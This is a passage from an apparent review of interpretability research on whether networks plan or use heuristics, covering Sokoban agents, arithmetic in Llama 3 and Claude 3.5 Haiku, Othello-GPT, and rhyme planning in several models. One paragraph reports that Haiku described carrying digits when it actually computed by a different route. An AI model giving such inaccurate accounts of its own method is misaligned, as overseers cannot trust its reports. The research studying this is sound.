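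None of these studies gave the agent a different kind of goal, such as keeping two boxes apart. The mechanism suggests that if an edit made an ordinary square register as a target in the path channels, the same kernels would extend a route to it. It also suggests that the network would have no way to represent a goal that is not a place to put a box, because the starting kernels detect boxes and targets and the extension kernels encode how boxes move. Settling conflicts by suppression could be useful in many other tasks, but here it operates on directions of movement across a grid.

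Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as domain-specific. Sokoban suits a search from both ends because boxes and targets are obvious places to start, which many problems lack. They also found preliminary signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence may help without being essential. Guez and colleagues had already used the recurrent design successfully in several other games, including one about collecting keys in the right order. They trained a new network for each game, so their results show that the design can learn different games, but not whether a planner learned in one game would be useful in another.

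## Heuristics found by reverse-engineering arithmetic and board games

The kernels in the Sokoban network are simple rules that together build a plan. In arithmetic and the board game Othello, however, researchers have found rules that give correct answers without planning. If training favours short descriptions, as the compression argument assumes, one would expect networks to learn the short method that schoolchildren use to add numbers of any length.

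### How four language models subtract

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024), all far weaker than today's best models. The models had to answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without written working. Most of the detailed results are for the smaller Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters and reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

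Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward steps in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Each neuron in these steps computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the result. The vector makes some answers more likely and others less likely. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

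Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules in three steps:

1. They recorded a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, which gives a grid of problems.
2. They listed the problems on which the neuron was most active or did most to promote the right answer.
3. They compared this list with the problems that fit a simple pattern, such as "the first number is even". If the overlap exceeded 60 percent, they counted the neuron as implementing that rule.

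In this way they matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. One of these neurons is active in subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem and pass information to later layers.

The neurons' combined support for a candidate answer r is roughly

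score(r) = Σₙ aₙ wₙ(r)

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and wₙ(r) is how strongly its vector promotes r. As an invented example, suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68. The first adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, the second to every number ending in 8, and the third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three points, although none of the rules would find it alone.

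### How much the rules explain

Nikankin and colleagues identified a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers, then replaced the activations of everything else with averages. The model kept 96 percent of its score for the correct answer. This figure covers whole layers, so it does not measure how much the named rules contribute. Two other experiments come closer to measuring that.

In the first experiment, they silenced every neuron that implements one rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it generally fell less on other problems. In the second experiment, they took one problem at a time and silenced neurons from several rules that apply to it. In Pythia, silencing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less.

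The rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The errors therefore don't seem to come from too few rules applying. Nikankin and colleagues can write down the rules and show that the output depends on them, but they cannot yet predict which problems the model will get wrong.

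The results also cover only a small part of each network. The 91 percent figure applies to neurons selected for their effect on short sums that the model answered correctly. It does not cover the other 98.5 percent of neurons in those layers, or what the same neurons do when the model writes an essay.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually. At each earlier stage, neurons that kept their role to the end already supplied an average of 79 percent of the rules' total contribution. The researchers saw no sign that the rules had replaced a different mechanism, and the model did not later switch to a compact one.

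This counts against the premise that training favours short descriptions, with two caveats. Gradient descent can find compact mathematical procedures, since small networks trained only on certain kinds of addition have learned them. The schoolbook method also works digit by digit, so a model that reads 226 as one token would first have to split it up. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading single digits might work differently.

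Later research has not settled the question. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the heuristic account to comparisons between quantities. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts such accounts with others that find more structured, digit-by-digit pathways, and concludes that a unified explanation is still missing. Part of the disagreement may be about labels, because the paper classes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as structured even though the components found in that study look much like Nikankin and colleagues' rules.

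### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influence which, then tested the resulting explanations by changing features in the original model.

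For 36 + 59, the model runs two paths in parallel. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get an approximate sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that acts like an entry in an addition table responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95.

The model takes the tens digit from its estimate instead of carrying a 1, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum for the answer to be correct. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 89 would give 85, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95. If this account is right, some of the model's mistakes should therefore be off by exactly ten.

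When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from human descriptions but learned to calculate through a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses a heuristic, an algorithm or a search.

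### A narrow rule with a broad scope

Lindsey and colleagues found that the table entry for 6 and 9, a simple rule, is also active in texts very different from written sums. One was a garbled table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. When an observation began at minute 6, the feature helped the model predict that it would end at minute 45.

Another was a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, the feature responded to the 6 in 36 and the 9 in 1959, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 because 9 + 9 = 18.

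The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the model activates features for 4 + 5 that by default push it to output 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model then uses the 9 to reach 27.

These findings complicate the idea that heuristics are context-bound. Shard theory defines a situation by a circuit's inputs, and the lookup feature is bound to a situation in that sense because it needs a 6 and a 9 to add. But those inputs can come from astronomy, publishing or accounts, so the feature is useful in many domains, like the habit of settling on a free time slot first.

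Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest some sharing too, though over a smaller range. About 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, and the rest were important for at least one other operation. If training made a shared lookup more accurate, every task that uses it could improve, so transfer between domains is not enough to show that a network has a general planner.

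The evidence for this wide reuse comes from a handful of examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also do not know how the model recognises that a journal reference requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. Those steps might consist of more rules or of something more general.

### An Othello board built from local rules

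In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned from lists of random legal moves and never received a picture of the board. More than 99 percent of its predicted moves are legal.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that probes could recover the board from the network's activations, and that editing the represented board could change the predicted moves. However, linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced these errors to the probes' labels, which marked each disc as black or white, while the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With labels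 changed to match, linear probes exceeded 99 percent accuracy from the middle layers onwards, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to control the model's moves.

The network therefore has an internal board and uses it, but it appears to compute that board with many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong because it does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers then correct the result.

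In a forward pass, a transformer can't easily keep one board and update it after each move, as a person would, because the finished board appears only in the upper layers and the lower layers at the next move can't access it. The network has to recompute the board from the list of moves, and one way to do this is to apply many partial rules in parallel.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-explained neurons with the trees, but much less accurately when they removed those neurons.

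They also tested individual rules by silencing the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move on a given square legal. Across the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules clearly matter, but in about two-thirds of cases the network had other ways to support the move.

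More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell below the 70 percent threshold. Some may follow rules too long for a four-question tree, and Singh and colleagues expect that others contribute to computations spread over many neurons. They cite research on circuits that track changes of ownership across moves without using such rules.

### Whether the rules form a coherent whole

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network tracks its world correctly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states without keeping any record of the board.

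They therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is possible in only one of those states, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that state. In a third test, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal option it ranked lowest.

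Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The models were excellent by ordinary measures. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new journeys. Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing Othello networks. In the first two columns of results, 1 is a perfect score.

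| Training data | Same state | Different states | Valid sequences with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Taxi: random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Othello: random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |

The first test is strict, since the model fails on a pair of sequences if, after the second sequence, it gives less than 1 percent probability to any step in any of 30 sampled continuations. The detour result is harder to dismiss. When each step had a 1 percent chance of a detour, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 66 percent.

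The training data made a large difference, because random sequences include examples of what to do after a strange move, which shortest routes and championship games rarely do. The Othello network trained on random games, the same kind of network that Singh and colleagues analysed, passed all three tests almost perfectly. A large set of local rules can therefore amount to a nearly coherent model of a world.

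Language models from 2023 and 2024 showed a similar gap on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored 0.21 when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements. A Qwen model had the best score on that test, 0.53.

### What carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a trained model relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

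The transformer predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses and positions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together separate heuristics. The odd formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a formula search will also return an arbitrary formula when predictions are merely inaccurate.

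In Othello, the models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The original training still helped, since a transformer that had learned to predict moves could later judge which colour had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch. The network evidently holds much information about the board, but it doesn't generalise from a few examples as if the board were its basic unit.

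In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure in physics to how the transformer received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

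What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, which determines the next position from the current and previous ones. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits better, so nothing in its training favoured Newton's law, even though that law applies more widely.

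An ellipse compactly describes every orbit in the data, so this network had learned more than a set of special cases. What it learned was still narrower than Newton's law, which also applies to falling apples. Liu and colleagues relied on probes rather than interventions. Their simulations also kept the sun's mass fixed, which made the force easier to learn.

### Tasks that do not call for search

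None of these experiments looked for competing candidates inside a network, and search would do little to improve performance on most of the tasks. Like the rules found in Llama 3, the schoolbook method for addition does not compare alternatives. Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so looking ahead would not have improved its predictions. Finding heuristics in these networks is therefore weak evidence about how networks handle tasks where looking ahead helps.

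Finding the shortest route across Manhattan is different because it could well involve search. But the coherence tests can't show whether the taxi models search, since a good search over a bad map also gives bad directions. A network can also use different mechanisms for different tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds with a lookup table, plans when it writes rhyming verse.

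## Rhyme planning in language models

To complete a rhyming couplet, a model has to end its second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end, but by then no rhyming word may fit. Or it could plan, choosing the last word before it starts the line and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku but found planning. Researchers have since looked for planning in many other models, and their results seem to conflict.

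### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues used the same approximate copy of Haiku as in their study of addition. For each prompt, they worked back from the output word through the features that most influenced it to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, because the copy does not reproduce every activation and uses the original's attention patterns, which the method does not explain. They therefore tested the graph, as before, by changing features in the original.

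They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, which the model processes as a token of its own:

1. At the end of "grab it", features for words that rhyme with "it" become active.
2. These switch on features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line.
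3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features act on other features that make "rabbit" the likely next word.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only at the line break.

The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activate features that normally precede comparisons, and these promote "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. Haiku had apparently produced "like" because it planned to end the line with "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen later based their two conditions for planning on this experiment, and this result meets both.

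It is harder to tell how often Haiku plans. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The injection can override the rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The 70 percent figure therefore measures how well the features control the ending, not how often the model uses them without injection.

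*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the replacement model used to trace its computation may have lacked the relevant features. The published examples also come from the roughly one in four prompts that circuit tracing explained well. The couplet is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a line, but it doesn't tell us much about how Haiku usually writes one.

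### The same couplet in a larger model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic re-examined the couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different method. They trained two copies of the model to translate its activations into ordinary text and back. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor succeeds. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

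At the line break after "grab it", the verbaliser described a humorous verse about an animal and repeatedly suggested "rabbit" as the ending. To find out whether Opus 4.6 used this information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation h at the line break:

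h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation, and α sets the size of the edit relative to it. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers.

The edit worked only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be degraded in the reconstruction.

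The text alone would be weak evidence of a plan, because the verbaliser is itself a language model that can complete rhymes and might infer "rabbit" from an activation that records only "carrot" and "grab it". The edit is better evidence, but it also turned carrots into cheese, so it may have changed what the model retained of the first line as well as its plan for the second. One edited line, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", keeps the comparison from the original. This line shows that information at the line break affects the last word, but not that the plan shapes the words before it.

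The verbaliser also produces false details. Its account of the couplet included a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. It also says the method takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

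### Four studies of open models

Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on Claude, so they use models whose parameters are public. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) looked for planning in rhymes and in answers to questions. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the token at which a model stores the rhyme it will use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared a couplet with programming tasks. Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets and simple grammar. In a model name such as Gemma-3-27B, "27B" means 27 billion parameters.

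| Study | What counts as planning | Models | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | An early activation affects a later rhyme or answer, and the words in between make it more likely | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Add the average difference between two rhymes or two answers, at one token | Some planning in every model, weaker in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a particular later word or concept and makes the model write words that suit it | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Weaken or strengthen chosen features | Choice between "a" and "an" reliable at 14B; couplets planned forward but hardly backward |
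| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activation at a token redirects the rhyme | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6B to 70B | Patch in the activation from a line with a different ending | Rhyme readable at the line break in many models, but used there only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Removing a feature for a later word deletes that word and changes the next word and others on the way | Gemma-2-2B, before and after instruction training | Subtract groups of features | Couplet improvised; of 60 programming tasks, 13 planned, 11 improvised and 36 unclassified |

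### Where models keep the rhyme

Even a model that improvises needs information about which sound to match. It can retrieve this information from the last word of the first line when it needs a rhyme. Finding the rhyme sound represented at the line break would suggest that the model has moved the information there in preparation for the next line.

Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at different tokens. In the largest model of each family, the probe did much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore gather information about the rhyme at the line break in text that needs to rhyme.

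Patching showed that most models do not use rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui took five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched one token at a time from one line into the other and counted how often the model's rhyme changed to match. When they patched every layer at the last word, the rhyme changed in about 75 percent of samples from both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 1 or 2 percent when they patched the line break.

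Gemma-3-27B was the exception. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but around layer 30 this effect fell sharply and patching the line break began to change the rhyme instead. Patching the line break at layer 33 alone changed the rhyme in 63 percent of samples. Five attention heads copy the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, and transferring only what they carry changed the rhyme in 57 percent of samples. These figures are rough because there were so few pairs, and at layer 33 the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

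Maar and colleagues found the same difference with steering. They could change the rhyme by steering at the last word in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. They also blocked Gemma-3-27B from using information from these two tokens. It still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but not when they blocked both, so the model seems to store the rhyme at both tokens.

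The model may retain a sound rather than a specific word. Replacing "fear" with "fright" leads to endings such as "night" or "light", and these experiments counted any word with the right sound. The sound "-ight" narrows the choice of final word but doesn't determine it. Haiku, by contrast, had features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit".

Two papers by Éric Jacopin on small models follow the Haiku experiment more closely. Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that injecting a rhyme into Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B worked at only one token, as it had in Haiku. According to a July correction, this token was the last one before the rhyme. An injection there can force the next word, so its success is compatible with improvisation.

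In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tested the line break directly in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In one set of samples, the injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 cases and left the rhyme unchanged. Copying the entire activation from a poem with a different rhyme changed the ending in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention.

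Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku result extends, not that it refutes it. The models are far smaller than Haiku, and the search favoured features that produce a word immediately, so it could have missed features that store a word for later. Jacopin also notes that Lindsey and colleagues do not report how strong their injections were. This omission matters given Shih and colleagues' results on oversized edits.

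### Whether earlier words prepare the rhyme

To plan backward, a model must also use the stored rhyme to choose the words that come before it. Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Hanna and Ameisen about whether models do this, partly because their tests measured different things.

For each of ten rhyme sounds, Maar and colleagues collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations at the last word or the line break. To steer from one sound to another, they added the difference between the averages, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token. After a test line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B favoured the continuation "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards "-ain", the continuation ended in "sun and rain".

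They then deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the model to finish what remained. After "And stood for years, enduring sun and", the word "rain" is an obvious choice even to a reader who doesn't know the line has to rhyme. If a model recovers the intended sound more often than chance without seeing the first line, the remaining words must contain hints of it. Every model did, at similar rates for lines written under steering and ordinary lines.

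Qwen3 represents a rhyme using separate features for vowels and final consonants. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the features for the original sound and strengthened those for another. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 percent, so these features affect a later word. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

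To test whether the changed words helped the model reach the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen kept steering it towards that rhyme but varied the second line it had to finish. The line was either the one the model had written under steering or the one it had originally written for the old rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often with both, which suggests that the changed words helped little.

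Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, so the model could take the rhyme from it. A hint such as "sun and" adds little when the model can get the required sound from the first line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made even slight preparation visible. A line may therefore contain hints of its rhyme that the model does not need in order to finish it.

The more sensitive test is also more likely to give a false positive. Lines that end in "pain" or "rain" often share a mood, so an average over 85 of them can include that mood as well as the sound. A gloomy second line would then make "pain" more likely even if the model had not planned to use the word. Steering towards a gloomy mood while keeping the rhyme fixed would show how much mood affects the result.

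Any preparation for the rhyme seems to happen late in the second line. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that attend to the end of the first line. In four couplets, copying these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered run recovered 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect at the point where the two versions of the line diverged. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar process in Qwen3, where features that detect the approaching end of a line cause the model to attend to earlier text for the rhyme.

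Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features for specific upcoming words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to models continuing a children's story, the larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase containing the word. This planning spans two or three words, whereas in Haiku the rhyme was planned before the line began and had already shaped the sentence by the word "like".

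### Articles and computer code

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test of planning than rhyme. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant", and to choose "an" correctly it must already represent the word "accountant". The smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a", which is usually right because "a" is more common than "an". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

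Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun in the larger models, including the 4B and 8B versions that often chose the wrong article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had been wrong. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct. Most of the effect on "an" disappeared when they held all other features fixed, so a noun feature such as "accountant" promotes "an" largely through other features that select the article.

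Hanna and Ameisen use a different task to address the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. In this task, five dogs were present and four have left. To write "there is 1", the model needs the answer before it writes the verb. Models with fewer than 14B parameters could work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models from one answer to another, for instance from "elephant" to "whale", and the article shifted in the right direction in all of them. This is consistent with the finding that only the 14B model was reliable, because a small shift in how often a model writes "an" is enough to pass this test. Many models that plan weakly would pass without choosing the correct article most of the time.

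Nainani and colleagues applied a stricter standard to Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features that promote a word the model has not yet written, subtracted them, and let the model continue. They counted a case as planning only if the next word changed, at least one other word before the promoted word changed, and the promoted word no longer appeared. On the "grab it" couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no planning by this standard. Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion ("had to") combined only at the last word to produce "habit".

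The same model did plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature for the "1" it would write later was active. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the instruction to use the second element, and the program failed.

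Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which follow the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers, and a position in these models can draw only on earlier text, so its activation can't contain a plan for this formula. Subtracting the feature probably disrupted how the model processed the task. Later tokens may still have held a real plan, but the example shows that even a strict test based on removal can falsely indicate planning when the removal causes general damage.

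Instruction training seems to improve the use of plans. Gemma-2-2B without this training solved all 11 tasks that the trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the trained version had planned. In the tetrahedral task, the untrained version had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Subtracting the minus sign's features restored the correct answer.

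### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their different standards for planning. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters because they count any measurable influence, while Hanna and Ameisen's figure of 14 billion is for reliable success on one grammatical choice. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for a specific word, so the sound features in Gemma-2-2B could not have qualified, although a stored sound can count in the other three studies. Ma and Rui test where a model keeps the rhyme, but a model that reads it from the last word of the first line can still use it to prepare the second line.

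Ma and Rui ran the same experiment on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B and got opposite results at the line break, so the difference comes from the models. Size alone does not explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. They leave open whether the cause is Gemma's design or its training.

It is also unclear how much the earlier words in a couplet help prepare the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, as did Hanna and Ameisen, but the two studies used different couplets and steering methods. Scoring one set of lines with and without the first line in the prompt would show whether the results conflict or the tests only differ in sensitivity.

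The largest difference in these results is between Haiku and the open models. None of these studies found an open model that chooses a specific last word at the line break and builds the whole line around it. Gemma-3-27B comes closest, because it moves information about the rhyme to the line break and its lines contain hints of the ending. The difference may exist because Haiku is more capable, or because circuit tracing reveals plans that averaging over many lines hides. Since planning grew stronger with size in several of these studies, results from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer are a poor guide to the largest current systems.

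### One planner or many

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that their models have "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than a single planning mechanism. They argue that a model learns to plan for a particular task when that task is common enough in training and the model has enough capacity to learn it. Planning is demanding because the model has to represent the later word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context. They add that next-word training may weaken the incentive to learn to plan.

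Several findings support the view that no single planner serves all tasks. Qwen3-14B plans its articles well but hardly plans its couplets. If one planner served both, we would expect the model to use it for both. Gemma-2-2B plans in some programs but improvises in others and in the poem. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head matters.

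Jacopin's comparison of rhyming with recalling facts is weaker evidence. In Llama 3.2 1B, the heads that recurred across rhyming prompts did not overlap with the main heads for factual recall. But the leading heads also differed between rhymes, and recalling a fact does not require planning, so the lack of overlap provides little evidence about how widely a planner would be shared.

These mechanisms can still use general parts. The features for planned words seem to represent the word itself, whether or not the model is planning to write it. Haiku's "green" feature, for example, responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings. The narrow part is the connection from the word to the text that prepares for it, such as an article, a comparison or a comma in a program. Haiku's lookup feature for adding 6 and 9 was general in the same way.

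For simple tasks like these, in models of up to about 30 billion parameters, the piecemeal account fits the evidence better than a single planner. This account may not hold for larger models. If small models learn separate heuristics because they lack the capacity for anything else, the compression argument suggests that a model with many more planning tasks to learn could eventually save space by using one procedure for all of them. Finding that procedure would require disabling a component that a large model relies on to plan poems, then checking whether the model also gets worse at planning code and ordinary prose.

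### Whether two candidate words amount to search

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two possible endings active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line ending in "habit" instead. A search would produce this result, since making the leading candidate worse changes the choice, but so would a simple sum of associations.

Suppose the sound of "grab it" gives "rabbit" and "habit" 2 points each, and "carrot" gives "rabbit" 1 more. Softmax turns scores of 3 and 2 into probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, so the model usually chooses "rabbit". If a researcher suppresses "rabbit", "habit" becomes the more likely choice. In this invented example, the model never works out what kind of line either word would require or how good that line would be. It chooses the word by heuristics, then writes towards it.

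*Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to interpret signals about options a model does not take, gives three explanations for why a researcher might be able to read such options from an activation. The model may have worked out where each option leads, the activation may encode general facts about what is possible, or the tool that reads the activation may have learned to fill in the alternatives. More than one of these can be true at once. In Haiku, the interventions make the third explanation unlikely, because changing the features changed the line. They don't show whether the model compared the lines that the two words would lead to.

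The competing formulas in Gemma-2-2B raise the same problem. The untrained model had features for both the right and the wrong continuation but produced the wrong one. It may have evaluated them badly, or it may have produced whichever was more strongly associated with the text so far, without evaluating them.

Haiku's couplet is therefore good evidence that the model looks ahead and has more than one candidate word available, but it does not show that the model evaluates those candidates, as search requires. Researchers could test for this by writing first lines that suggest two rhyming words equally strongly, where only one of them can end a sensible second line. If the model's representation of the unsuitable word weakened at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the model would have to be taking account of where each word leads. Similarly, in the Sokoban network,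 a wall at the end of a route weakens the arrows that lead to it.

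## A shared set of representations for flexible reasoning

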